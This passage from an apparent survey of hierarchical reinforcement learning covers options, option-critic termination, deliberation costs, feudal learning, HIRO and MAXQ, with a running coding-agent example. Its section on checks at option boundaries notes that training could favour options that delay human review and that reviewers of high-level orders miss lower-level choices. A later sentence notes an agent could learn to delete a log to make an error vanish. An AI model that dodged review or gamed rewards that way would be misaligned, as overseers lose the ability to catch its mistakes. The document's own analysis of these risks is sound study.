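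The best call-and-return policy ran from landmark to landmark and took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent could turn towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, and it took 474 steps. The best path in primitive actions took 425 steps, so interruption removed 126 of the 175 extra steps that the call-and-return policy took. Interruption added little computation, because the agent had already worked out the option values and only had to compare them as it moved. Sutton and colleagues call this a "nearly free improvement".

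In the second demonstration, the agent had to move a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option took the mass from 0 to 1, and the other took it to 2 from any position beyond 0.5. Each option ended only when the mass was almost exactly on target and almost at rest. Under call-and-return, the agent had to bring the mass to a halt at 1 and then accelerate again, so the task took over 200 steps. With interruption, the task took 121 steps.

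Time was lost because each controller applied a force proportional to the distance from its own target, so at position 0.5 the second pushed three times as hard as the first. A driver who stopped at every junction before planning the next stretch of road would lose time in the same way.

Both tasks suit interruption because their options end where the agent has no reason to stop. The hallway options in the rooms experiment end at doorways the agent has to pass through anyway, so interrupting them would help less.

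### Reconsidering at every step

In the extreme case, the agent reconsiders at every step and always picks the option with the highest value, so no option needs to run for longer than one step before the agent chooses again. Sutton and colleagues point out that options can still speed up planning here, because the agent calculated their values on the assumption that it would run each one to its end. In the landmark task, the agent would head at each step for the landmark it expected to give the quickest route, even though it might never arrive there.

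An agent that computes hierarchically therefore may not show long commitments in its behaviour, which makes its levels hard to identify from outside. An agent that interrupts its options cuts corners, so an observer can't infer the landmarks from where it turns. Steady behaviour doesn't reveal a commitment either, because an agent that chooses the same landmark a hundred times in a row moves just like one that chose it once and kept to it.

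### Learning when to stop

In these examples a designer wrote the termination conditions by hand. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how an agent can learn them from the task reward, together with the options' policies and the policy over options. The designer only has to specify the number of options. Each termination condition $\beta_o$ has adjustable parameters $\vartheta$, and whenever the agent arrives in a state $s'$ with option $o$ running, it updates them:

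$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\, \bigl[Q(s', o) - V(s')\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the advantage of continuing the running option over choosing again. The update makes the option less likely to stop in $s'$ when this advantage is positive and more likely when it is negative. After six failed attempts to reproduce the crash, the advantage is $0.43 - 0.5 = -0.07$, so the update would make the coding agent more likely to stop there next time. Bacon and colleagues note that this resembles interruption, which forces the option to stop when the advantage is negative.

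"The Option-Critic Architecture" tests its method on a grid of four rooms. The goal starts in the east doorway and moves to a random cell in the lower right room after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered from the move faster than two agents that used only primitive actions. It had also learned the original task about as fast, although it had to learn its options at the same time. Its options were more likely to end near doorways, where the hand-written options of Sutton and colleagues also ended.

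That result suggests that the reward can reveal where options ought to end, but the update rule is biased towards stopping. If the agent always picks the best option, $V(s')$ is the value of the best option in $s'$, and no running option can be worth more than that. The advantage is then zero or negative, so the update never lowers the stopping probability. Estimation errors strengthen the bias because they can make the best option look worse than another. If the agent occasionally picks options at random, $V$ falls slightly below the best value, which weakens the bias. Klissarov and colleagues describe how the agent can learn to end every option after one step, which reduces the hierarchy to flat control.

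In the opposite collapse, a single option with a flexible enough policy can learn the whole task and never need to stop. Neither collapse necessarily reduces the agent's reward, because the forty calls of a repair earn the same whether they belong to forty options, three or one. Task reward alone may therefore not determine where one option ends and the next begins.

### A price on switching

In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) also argue that good options are those that help an agent with limited computation learn and plan faster, because an agent with unlimited computation can do without options. They assume that following an option takes little computation and choosing one takes a lot, so they penalize the agent by a deliberation cost $\eta$ each time it switches.

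Suppose an option continues with the same probability $\kappa$ after every step. Its expected discounted duration is $d = 1/(1 - \gamma\kappa)$, so the average cost per step is

$$\frac{\eta}{d} = (1 - \gamma\kappa)\,\eta.$$

Longer options spread the cost of a choice over more steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the cost per step is $\eta$ for an option that always stops after one step ($\kappa = 0$), $0.175\eta$ for one that lasts six steps on average ($\kappa = 5/6$), and about $0.06\eta$ for one that lasts twenty ($\kappa = 0.95$).

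The agent then maximises its expected reward minus $\eta$ times the expected discounted number of switches. In the update for the termination condition, the bracketed term becomes the advantage plus $\eta$, with the switching costs included in the values. For example, if the running option is worth 0.02 less than a fresh choice, an $\eta$ of 0.05 changes the term from $-0.02$ to $+0.03$, and the option becomes longer instead of shorter. The margin $\eta$ also makes the agent less likely to switch because of small errors in its estimates. Harb and colleagues report better performance and more interpretable options on Atari video games.

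The switching cost mainly discourages switches that the agent can avoid. After six failed attempts to reproduce the crash, the coding agent will eventually have to switch to a rollback. With $\eta = 0.1$, switching now is worth $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, and switching after fourteen more calls is worth $0.99^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 0.35$, so the agent still gives up early.

The deliberation cost is the best reason so far to think that the boundary between levels could be more than a convention. If $\eta$ measured the actual time or money spent on a decision, the length of an option would follow from facts about the agent and its task. But the boundary would still depend on the agent's hardware, since a faster processor would lower $\eta$ and shorten options even if the task stayed the same. It would also depend on how computation is weighed against reward, because doubling every reward has the same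 effect as halving $\eta$. In practice the designer chooses $\eta$. If it is too large, the bracket is positive in every state, and training produces an option that never ends.

### Termination in recent work

Option-critic is still in use. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) adopts it as its working model. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) draws on its termination rule for neural networks that divide their work among specialised parts. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed $\eta$ with a cost that the agent learns for each combination of state and option, whereas an earlier variant assumed that the cost depended only on how long the option had run. With a learned cost, the designer doesn't have to choose one number for all situations, but the boundary between levels then also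 depends on how that cost is trained.

Other researchers have abandoned learned termination. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. The higher level chooses how to weight five rewards, for things like exploring the map, eating and finding better armour, and the lower level acts to maximise the weighted sum. The higher level also chooses how long each weighting applies, as a power of two from 1 to 128 steps, so the point at which it gets control back is fixed from the start. Because the lower level maximises the weighted sum instead of the task reward, it has an incentive to keep its behaviours distinct.

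The agent learned more slowly than its rivals at first, but overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished ahead at 40 billion. To test whether it did better because the higher level gave more weight to distant rewards, Matthews and colleagues varied that level's discount factor and kept the lower level's at 0.999. This made little difference, and the best results came when the two were about equal. Even with a discount factor near 0.99, the agent beat a flat agent that used 0.9995. They attribute the gain to better exploration and concede that the experiment was limited. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a level that decides less often must have a longer time horizon, as the word "strategic" implies.

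### Checks at option boundaries

When a person supervises an agent through the higher level, the point at which that level regains control affects how soon they can catch a mistake. Suppose a person has to approve each option when the coding agent chooses it. In a repair of forty calls, they are asked three times, before the agent reproduces the crash, before it writes the fix and before it tests the fix. If the agent makes a mistake on one of the thirty calls spent writing the fix, and the mistake is equally likely to fall on any of them, the agent makes another 14.5 calls on average before the next check. Checking every call would expose the mistake sooner but would require forty reviews.

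A rule that requires approval for each new option doesn't fix the number of reviews if the agent learns its own termination conditions. Over forty steps, the person approves forty times if the options have collapsed to single steps, but only once if one option never ends. A developer who raises $\eta$ reduces the number of reviews without changing the rule. If training includes the delay caused by a review in the penalty for switching, it will favour options that put off the next review.

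A check at the start of an option can make up for its rarity by looking further ahead. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, build on shielding, a technique that blocks an agent's unsafe actions or makes them less likely. Their starting point is a shield that estimates the probability that the next action is safe. They extend it to whole options by multiplying these probabilities along the option's path and averaging over the paths it might take:

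$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\Bigr],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps the option lasts. If each of the thirty calls in "write a fix" were 99% safe, a check on single calls would find nothing alarming, but the whole option would be only 74% safe. The agent learns these estimates from experience and doesn't need a model of its environment. The shield then multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results. If the agent would otherwise pick equally often between options that are 60% and 90% safe, it now picks the first 40% of the time. A risky option becomes less likely, but the shield rules it out only if its estimated safety is zero.

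Ascari and colleagues tested the method on simulated city maps, where each option drove the agent to the next intersection in one direction. On one map the agent had a 30% chance at every step of having to repeat its last move, so it could fail to brake in front of pedestrians. With the option shield, the agent committed 98% fewer safety violations than with the one-step shield when it had learned the safety estimates beforehand, and 75% fewer when it learned them during training. They couldn't make this comparison on a larger map because the agent with the one-step shield never learned to reach the goal.

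The experiment shows that looking ahead helps, not that rarer checks are safer. The one-step shield checked more often but looked only at the neighbouring cells, so by the time it detected a danger it could be too late to brake. The conditions were also favourable, since the safety rules were correct, the sensors had no noise, and the options were fixed in advance. An agent that was still revising its options would also be changing the behaviour that the safety estimates describe.

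A controller can check an option at every step and still look ahead to the option's end. Ascari and colleagues train their estimator on every step within an option, so it can also estimate from intermediate states how safe the rest of the option is. A designer could consult it at each step and interrupt the option when the estimate fell too low, although Ascari and colleagues did not test this. Such a rule would also need to estimate what happens after the interruption, because a coding agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave the service in a worse state than one that finishes. The theorem of Sutton and colleagues does not rule this out, since it covers only expected reward.

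## What changes when higher levels set goals for lower ones?

In option-critic, every option learns from the same task reward, and the designer has to penalize switching between options to keep the levels separate. Feudal reinforcement learning separates the levels by giving them different rewards. A manager sets a goal, and a worker earns reward for reaching it. Manager and worker are parts of one agent. A hierarchy can have several layers, in which each manager below the top is also a worker for the one above. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) named the method after the feudal fiefdom, which they considered an extreme model of control because managers have absolute power to set tasks for those directly below them and to reward or punish them.

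### Reward hiding and information hiding

Under the principle of reward hiding, a manager rewards a worker for doing what it ordered, whether or not this serves the manager's own goal. Suppose the coding agent has a manager that orders "reproduce the crash" and a worker that makes the tool calls. The worker is rewarded for reproducing the crash even if the repair later fails. It gets no reward if it doesn't reproduce the crash but happens to change a setting that fixes it, even though this achieves the manager's goal. The worker can therefore learn from mistaken orders too, and may become good at small tasks before the agent has completed the large one.

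Under information hiding, each level sees only the detail it needs for its own choices. The coding agent's manager would know that the worker had reproduced the crash and how many calls this took, but not which log lines the worker had read. The worker would see the log lines and the command it was given, but not the larger task its manager was trying to complete.

Hiding detail leaves each level with fewer states to learn about, but Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a worker could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the larger task. More seriously, the manager's coarse view may not be Markov. If "crash reproduced" covers both a case in which the logs survive and one in which the worker has overwritten them, the right next order depends on a detail that the manager can't see. Dayan and Hinton concede that this can make a problem insoluble.

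The worker doesn't need to understand an order at first, because the order is part of its state and it learns which actions earn reward while that order is in force. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats the worker as a set of behaviours from which the manager selects, much as a policy over options selects an option. Unlike an option, a feudal order specifies a result and leaves the method to the worker. However, the survey notes that the commands and their rewards must be in place before learning begins.

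### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton tested the idea on a maze in which the agent had to find a goal. They repeatedly divided the grid into quarters, down to single squares, and gave each area a manager. An 8 × 8 maze then has four levels: the whole maze, 4 quarters, 16 blocks and 64 squares. Managers at the middle levels could order a move north, south, east or west to a neighbouring area, or a search for the goal within the current one. The top manager could only order a search, and the lowest level could only move.

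Every level always has an order in force, so this system avoids the switching between levels that Hollnagel and colleagues objected to. A manager regains control when the agent moves from one area to another at that manager's level of detail, so the timing of its decisions depends on the agent's progress through the maze rather than a fixed interval. But the system needs a timeout for impossible orders, such as an order to search for the goal in the wrong area.

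Each level used Q-learning to estimate path lengths, given the agent's current area and the order from above. It updated an estimate only when the agent changed area at that level and the levels below had carried out their orders. Otherwise, a manager's estimates would have reflected the results of orders that were not carried out.

On a 32 × 32 maze, the feudal agent at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many actions on orders that could not succeed. Later it learned much faster, since one high-level order could send it to a distant part of the maze. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the agent had to learn not to search in the old place, but it already knew how to get around. Tests on other mazes suggested that the feudal agent overtakes Q-learning sooner as the task becomes more complex. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune the learning parameters and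 advise caution in interpreting the results. Dividing the maze into areas also led to some poor routes, such as going north from one square when south would have been better.

### Dietterich's objection

Dietterich (2008; first published in 2000) objects in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that the feudal algorithm suits one specific kind of problem and "does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy". He does not object to local rewards themselves, which MAXQ also uses.

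Dayan and Hinton largely concede that the usefulness of their method depends on the kind of problem. It needs a plausible managerial system, preferably one based on a natural division of the state space. A maze has such a division because neighbouring squares belong together and "go east" makes sense at every scale, but the states of a software repair have no comparable layout.

Convergence is difficult because each level learns while the other is changing. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of results. But the results of the manager's order "reproduce the crash" depend on the worker's skill, which improves with practice, and the worker's future rewards depend on which orders the manager gives next.

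A recent proof shows that a feudal algorithm can converge, although not the algorithm of 1993. In the two-level method of Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the manager picks a goal every $T$ base steps, the worker acts at every step, and both use Q-learning. On the $n$th update the worker's step size is $\alpha(n)$ and the manager's is $\beta(n)$. Both shrink over time, but the manager's shrinks faster:

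$$\frac{\beta(n)}{\alpha(n)} \to 0.$$

The manager then changes slowly enough for the worker to adapt, so the manager in effect learns about a worker that already does its best. If the sets of states, actions and goals are finite, and both levels keep exploring while gradually settling on their best choices, the estimates converge with probability 1 under some further technical conditions.

Manenti and Iannelli interpret the limit as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither level could get more of its own reward by changing only its own policy. They argue that it is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the manager is the leader and chooses with the follower's best reply in mind. This gives the manager's authority a formal meaning.

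This answers the complaint that the end point is undefined, but the end point need not be the best policy for the task. The designer chooses the goals and the worker's reward, and the theorem holds for any bounded reward. If the coding agent's worker were rewarded whenever the error disappeared from the log, the agent could converge on deleting the log. But in a small grid world where the worker was rewarded for reaching the tile the manager had picked, the agent collected as much reward as one trained by ordinary Q-learning.

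### FeUdal Networks

Later researchers wanted managers that could work without a ready-made map. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network with one manager and one worker to play video games. The manager converts what is on the screen into a list of numbers, its own learned summary $s_t$ of the state, and sets a goal $g_t$, which is a direction in which that summary should change. The worker earns an extra reward for moving that way:

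$$r_t^I = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\bigl(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 if the state has moved exactly in the direction set $i$ steps ago, 0 if it has moved at right angles, and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. The reward is the average of these cosines over the last $c$ goals. The manager learns from the game's reward alone. If $c$ steps go better than predicted, the manager becomes more likely to set the direction in which the state moved.

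Vezhnevets and colleagues relaxed reward hiding by having the worker maximise the game's reward plus $\alpha$ times the manager's reward, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A strictly feudal version, in which the worker received only the manager's reward, performed worse.

The goals that emerged were often recognisable. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to collect a key long before scoring anything else, two of them matched the ladder and the key, places that earlier researchers had specified by hand. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* notes that this method is limited to two layers, while the original feudal scheme allows any number.

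### HIRO

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIRO, which controls simulated four-legged robots. Its manager doesn't learn a language of goals. Each goal is a desired change in the robot's position and posture, and the worker's reward is minus the distance that remains:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert.$$

Suppose the robot stands at (0, 0) and the goal, considering only position, is a change of (3, 4). If the worker moves it to (0, 1), the remaining change is (3, 3) and the reward is $-\sqrt{18} \approx -4.24$. The remaining change becomes the goal for the next step, so the target stays in the same place. The worker gets a useful signal from the first step, before the robot receives any task reward.

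HIRO reuses stored experience so that it needs less new data, but old records can become misleading as the worker changes. Suppose the manager once set a goal of moving five units east, and an early worker moved the robot one unit north instead. The record links the goal "five east" with the result "one north", though the present worker would reach that goal. HIRO therefore replaces the recorded goal with one that better fits what happened. It considers ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random goals near that change. It keeps the one for which the present worker would most probably have taken the recorded actions. Here the new goal might be "one north", which matches the recorded result and gives the manager accurate data to learn from.

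Without this relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two in which the robot had to push a block out of its way or into a chasm. Nachum, Lee and colleagues also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which removes the problem altogether. This method beat HIRO on a simple gathering task but did worse on the harder navigation tasks, which call for different movements at different stages.

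### The manager's clock is a setting

Both systems used a horizon of ten steps, chosen by the researchers. Vezhnevets and colleagues set $c = 10$, which covered forty frames of the game because their agent repeated each action four times. HIRO's manager issued a goal every ten steps, or one second of simulated time. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, call the interval a "hyperparameter", a number that the researcher sets before training.

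Varying the horizon had modest effects. In the 2019 experiments, the interval over which HIRO's manager learned had to be longer than one step on two of the four tasks, but longer intervals brought no consistent improvement. When Vezhnevets and colleagues reduced their manager's horizon to one step, performance fell by less than when they removed or altered other parts of the system.

At the usual ten-step setting, the manager in FeUdal Networks still produces a new direction at every step, so it isn't slower than the worker in the ordinary sense. The worker acts on the sum of the recent directions, each of which points ten steps ahead.

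Manenti and Iannelli's proof needs a slow manager only in the sense that the manager must eventually revise its estimates more slowly than the worker does. This limits the speed of learning but leaves the designer to choose $T$, the interval between decisions. None of these systems derives the manager's longer time scale from the task. In these systems, a manager whose horizon shrinks to a single step is still a manager, because it still sets the worker's goals.

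### Authority as a marker of level

Feudal learning thus suggests that, regardless of timescale, one decision is at a higher level than another if it sets the goal for which the other earns reward. Dayan and Hinton's information hiding suggests a second criterion, that the higher level sees less detail, but this doesn't hold up in later systems, which leaves only authority over goals. Manenti and Iannelli's manager and worker both see the full state, and so do HIRO's. The worker also sees the manager's goal, so if anything it sees more.

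This criterion covers every decision in a strict feudal hierarchy, where only the lowest level acts on the world. It also works for the single-command rollback, because the manager's order to restore the earlier version and the worker's call that does so are separate decisions, each with one label. But the labels identify only which level made a decision, not how much depended on it. A manager that gives vague orders leaves strategic choices to its worker. If the order is "stop the crashes", for example, the worker chooses between repair and rollback, and a person who approves only the manager's orders will never see that choice.

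Changing the base step affects one level's authority over another less than it affects how many steps a decision lasts. If the manager ordered the worker to reproduce a crash, that remains true whether the log records keystrokes or tool calls. A log that records only finished stages omits the worker's choices, but the remaining choices keep their order. Numerical settings are less robust. When Vezhnevets and colleagues transferred agents trained with each action repeated four times to a version of the games without repetition, they had to manually multiply the manager's horizon by four, but they did not have to adjust the manager's authority over the worker.

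The criterion doesn't fix the number of levels. Dayan and Hinton call their division into quarters "fairly arbitrary". A 16 × 16 maze has five levels if each side of an area is halved, and three if each side is cut into four. Dividing the coding agent by authority also doesn't reproduce Michon's three levels, because one manager both chooses between repair and rollback and orders the stages of the repair. The strategic and tactical decisions therefore fall at the same level. A designer could separate them by adding a middle manager, but the criterion gives no reason to do so.

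An outside observer can only partly check a higher level's authority over a lower one. Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded goals during play, gave the lower-level worker one of them for a whole episode, and watched what it did. In Seaquest, a submarine game, one such goal made the worker swim up for air. An auditor could test a planner and an executor the same way, by changing the planner's message and seeing whether the executor's behaviour followed. This requires access to the channel between them. A log of tool calls doesn't give that access, and a single network that plans and acts may have no such channel.

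An agent's network structure may not show whether one level sets goals for another. Vezhnevets and colleagues also trained a version with exactly the same network but without the worker's extra reward for following the manager's goals, and adjusted the manager's output through the worker's errors. They describe goals trained in this way as internal variables with no meaning of their own. Someone inspecting the finished agent would have to learn from the developer whether the manager had rewarded the worker during training. Authority can also be a matter of degree, since the weight $\alpha$ determines how much the manager's reward counts relative to the game's. When the planner and executor are one model under different instructions, the planner may never have rewarded the executor, in which case its authority consists only in the executor's tendency to follow its messages.

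## How does MAXQ divide a task and its value among subtasks?

Like feudal reinforcement learning, Dietterich's MAXQ rewards each part of an agent for doing its own job, but it relates the parts differently. A programmer divides the task into subtasks that call one another like subroutines in a computer program, and the agent learns how to carry out each one. The value of the whole task is a sum of terms that each belong to one subtask.

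### Subtasks and the Taxi problem

A MAXQ subtask $i$ has three parts:

- The stopping rule $T_i$ divides the states into active states, in which the subtask can run, and terminal states, in which it ends.
- The set $A_i$ contains the actions that the agent may take during the subtask. These can be primitive actions or other subtasks.
- The local reward $\tilde{R}_i$ scores the terminal states. It is usually 0 for states that meet the subtask's goal and negative for the others.

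The basic theory of options assumes that each option's policy is already written. In MAXQ, the programmer specifies only when a subtask ends and how good each terminal state is, and the agent learns the policy. The learned subtask is still an option, whose termination probability is 0 in active states and 1 in terminal states.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, four of which (Red, Blue, Green and Yellow) are pick-up and drop-off points. In each episode, the taxi starts in a random square and has to take a passenger from one of the four points to another, or sometimes to the same one. Its six primitive actions are four moves (north, south, east and west), Pickup and Putdown. The reward is −1 for each action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. There are 25 taxi positions, five passenger locations (the four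 points and the taxi) and four destinations, which makes $25 \times 5 \times 4 = 500$ states.

The programmer divides the task into four subtasks:

| Subtask | Goal | What it can call |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Complete the whole trip | Get, Put |
| Get | Have the passenger in the taxi | Navigate, Pickup |
| Put | Have the passenger at the destination | Navigate, Putdown |
| Navigate($t$) | Have the taxi at point $t$ | The four moves |

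These relations form a task graph, with an arrow from each subtask to everything it can call. The graph must be acyclic, so no subtask can call itself, directly or through other subtasks. While the taxi drives to a passenger at Red, Root waits for Get to finish, and Get waits for Navigate(Red). When the taxi arrives, Navigate ends and Get regains control. Get and Put both use Navigate, so the agent has to learn the way to Red only once.

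### How the value divides

Let $Q(i, s, a)$ be the reward that the agent can expect during subtask $i$ if it calls $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policies until $i$ ends. If the call to $a$ lasts $N$ steps, the rewards divide into those that arrive during the call and those that arrive after it:

$$Q(i, s, a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} r_N\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^N r_{N+1} + \gamma^{N+1} r_{N+2} + \dots\bigr].$$

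The first term is the value of the called activity, $V(a, s)$. The second is the value of finishing the parent subtask afterwards, which Dietterich calls the completion function, $C(i, s, a)$. Therefore

$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).$$

If $a$ is a primitive action, $V(a, s)$ is its expected reward. If $a$ is a subtask, $V(a, s)$ is the $Q$ value of the first action or subtask that $a$'s policy calls, and that $Q$ value divides in the same way. Each subtask is thus an SMDP in which $V(a, s)$ acts as the reward for choosing $a$.

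Suppose the passenger is at Red, one move north of the taxi, and wants to go to Blue, seven moves from Red. There is no discounting, since each trip ends. Following the calls from Root down to the first move gives

$$V(\text{Root}, s) = V(\text{North}, s) + C(\text{Navigate}, s, \text{North}) + C(\text{Get}, s, \text{Navigate}) + C(\text{Root}, s, \text{Get}).$$

The move north has a reward of $-1$. Navigate ends there, so its completion value is 0. Completing Get takes one Pickup, so its completion value is $-1$. Completing Root takes seven moves and a Putdown, at $-1$ each, and brings a reward of 20, so its completion value is 12. The sum is $-1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10$, which equals 20 minus 1 for each of the trip's ten actions. Dietterich proves that this division is exact for any task graph and any policies for its subtasks.

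The agent learns the completion function from experience. When a call to $a$ returns in state $s'$ after $N$ steps, the agent updates

$$C(i, s, a) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, C(i, s, a) + \alpha\, \gamma^N \max_{a'} \bigl[V(a', s') + C(i, s', a')\bigr].$$

For example, if the agent estimates $C(\text{Root}, s, \text{Get})$ at 8 but correctly values the rest of the trip at 12, a step size of 0.25 raises the estimate to 9.

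The local reward is not part of the task's own reward, so including it in $C$ would make the parent's values wrong. Dietterich's full algorithm, MAXQ-Q, therefore learns a second completion function that includes the local reward, and uses this function only to choose actions within the subtask.

MAXQ-Q converges with probability 1 under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning. Dietterich's proof begins with the primitive actions and works up the task graph. A subtask's best policy depends on the subtasks it calls but not on those that call it, so once the policies of the lower subtasks converge, the learning problem for the subtasks above them stops changing. The agent must break ties in a fixed order, because two policies that are equally good for a subtask can leave its parent in different states.

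### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

MAXQ-Q finds a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks it calls. This can differ from a hierarchically optimal policy, which is the best of all the policies the task graph permits. As with options, the best policy overall may be better than either.

Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move has a reward of $-1$. A subtask called Exit ends when the robot leaves the first room, and another subtask takes it from there to the goal. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower. Suppose the robot starts three moves from the upper door and two from the lower, and the local reward for Exit is 0 at both doors. The robot leaves by the lower door and takes $2 + 6 = 8$ moves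 to reach the goal, although the upper door would have taken $3 + 2 = 5$, even though its policy for each subtask is locally optimal.

The programmer can correct this by changing the local reward for Exit to −2 at the upper exit and −6 at the lower, so that the robot compares −5 with −8. But the programmer must then know the value of the rest of the task from each exit, which the agent was supposed to learn. In 1995, Dean and Lin described a method that starts with guesses for these values and revises them after solving the task. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it must solve the task repeatedly and may be no faster than solving it without a hierarchy.

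*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out another remedy, which is to make the relevant features of the state parameters of the subtask. If the door were a parameter of Exit, for example, Root would choose between Exit(upper) and Exit(lower) by comparing the value of each full route. Repairing the policy this way would also move the choice of door up a level, from Exit to Root.

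The coding agent can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the local reward for "write a fix" is higher when the subtask takes fewer calls. A patch that takes 20 calls to write and 25 to test would then earn a higher local reward than one that takes 30 to write and 4 to test, although the second takes 11 fewer calls overall.

Badly chosen stopping rules can cause worse failures. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the second subtask counts both leaving the second room and reaching the goal as successes. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot returns to the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever. Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in complex tasks.

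### What each subtask can ignore

Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it lets the agent learn each subtask without considering why it was called. Unlike a hierarchically optimal way out of the first room, a recursively optimal one doesn't depend on where the goal is, so the agent can ignore the goal's position while learning Exit and reuse the result for any goal.

This is state abstraction. According to Dietterich, in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton couldn't prove that their method converged because their information hiding was an unsafe form of it. Dietterich gives five conditions under which an agent can safely ignore a feature of the state or avoid storing a value, and proves that MAXQ-Q still converges when they hold:

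- **Subtask irrelevance.** The feature affects neither the rewards during the subtask nor the way the relevant features change. On the way to Red, the taxi can ignore where the passenger is and wants to go.
- **Leaf irrelevance.** The feature doesn't affect the expected reward of a primitive action. A move always costs 1, so the agent needs one value for North instead of 500.
- **Result distribution irrelevance.** The feature doesn't affect the outcome of a call. Wherever the taxi starts, Get ends with the passenger aboard at the pick-up point, so Root can ignore the starting square when it estimates the value of what comes after Get.
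- **Termination.** Finishing the called subtask always finishes its parent too, so the completion value is 0. When Put succeeds, the whole trip is over.
- **Shielding.** In a given state, every chain of calls that leads to the subtask includes one that has already ended. The subtask can't run there, so the agent needs no values for it. (This has nothing to do with the safety shields of Ascari and colleagues.)

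Flat Q-learning on the Taxi problem stores a value for each of six actions in 500 states, or 3,000 in all. MAXQ stores the expected rewards of the primitive actions and the completion values of each subtask:

| Values stored | Without abstraction | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Completion values in Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Completion values in Get | 1,000 | 104 |
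| Completion values in Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values in Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

With abstraction, for example, Navigate needs 400 values, one for each combination of four moves, 25 squares and four targets. Without abstraction, it also needs separate values for every position and destination of the passenger. Flat Q-learning can't save storage in this way because its value for a move includes the rest of the trip, which depends on where the passenger is going.

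The third condition usually fails when the agent discounts future rewards. The delivery is then worth less the longer Get takes, and that time depends on where the taxi starts. Root would have to distinguish all 25 starting squares, so it would need 400 values instead of 16. Dietterich concludes that MAXQ is less effective with discounting.

Sometimes the programmer also has to decide which subtask is responsible for a reward. Suppose the taxi can run out of fuel, which ends the trip with a reward of −20. The fuel level shouldn't affect the route to Red, but the penalty arrives during a move, so the agent can't predict the rewards of Navigate without considering fuel. Dietterich has the programmer assign the penalty to Root, which decides when to refuel. He found it easy to divide rewards this way in the problems he studied, but he had no algorithm for doing it.

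### Learning results

Dietterich tested MAXQ-Q on a harder version of the Taxi problem. Moves went in the wrong direction 20% of the time, and once the taxi had carried the passenger one square from the pick-up point, the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3. He tuned each method separately and averaged the results over 100 runs. With state abstraction, MAXQ-Q reached the best performance that the task graph permits after about 40,000 primitive actions, while flat Q-learning needed roughly twice as many. Without state abstraction, MAXQ-Q learned more slowly than flat Q-learning, although its subtasks lasted just as long as they did with abstraction. The advantage on this task therefore came mostly from letting the agent ignore parts of the state, and acting on several time scales was not enough.

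Flat Q-learning eventually did better than strict call-and-return execution because a taxi already driving to the old destination was slow to respond when the passenger changed it. Dietterich then gradually reduced the number of steps before control returned to Root, until the agent chose again from Root at every step. This extends interruption to every layer of the task graph, and MAXQ-Q also reached optimal performance with this change.

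In a second experiment, the agent had to travel between random squares of a 10 × 10 maze by way of landmarks. MAXQ-Q with state abstraction learned about three times as fast as flat Q-learning. But its routes were about one move longer on average, even when it chose afresh at every step.

### Hierarchies of abstract machines

In MAXQ, the programmer specifies goals and the agent works out the behaviour, whereas in Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, the designer writes the behaviour as a program with gaps that the agent fills. A hierarchy of abstract machines (HAM) consists of small programs called machines, which have four kinds of internal state. A machine performs a primitive action in an action state, starts another machine in a call state, and returns control to its caller in a stop state. In a choice state, the agent has to learn which of several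 next steps to take. A HAM can leave every action open or specify a complete solution.

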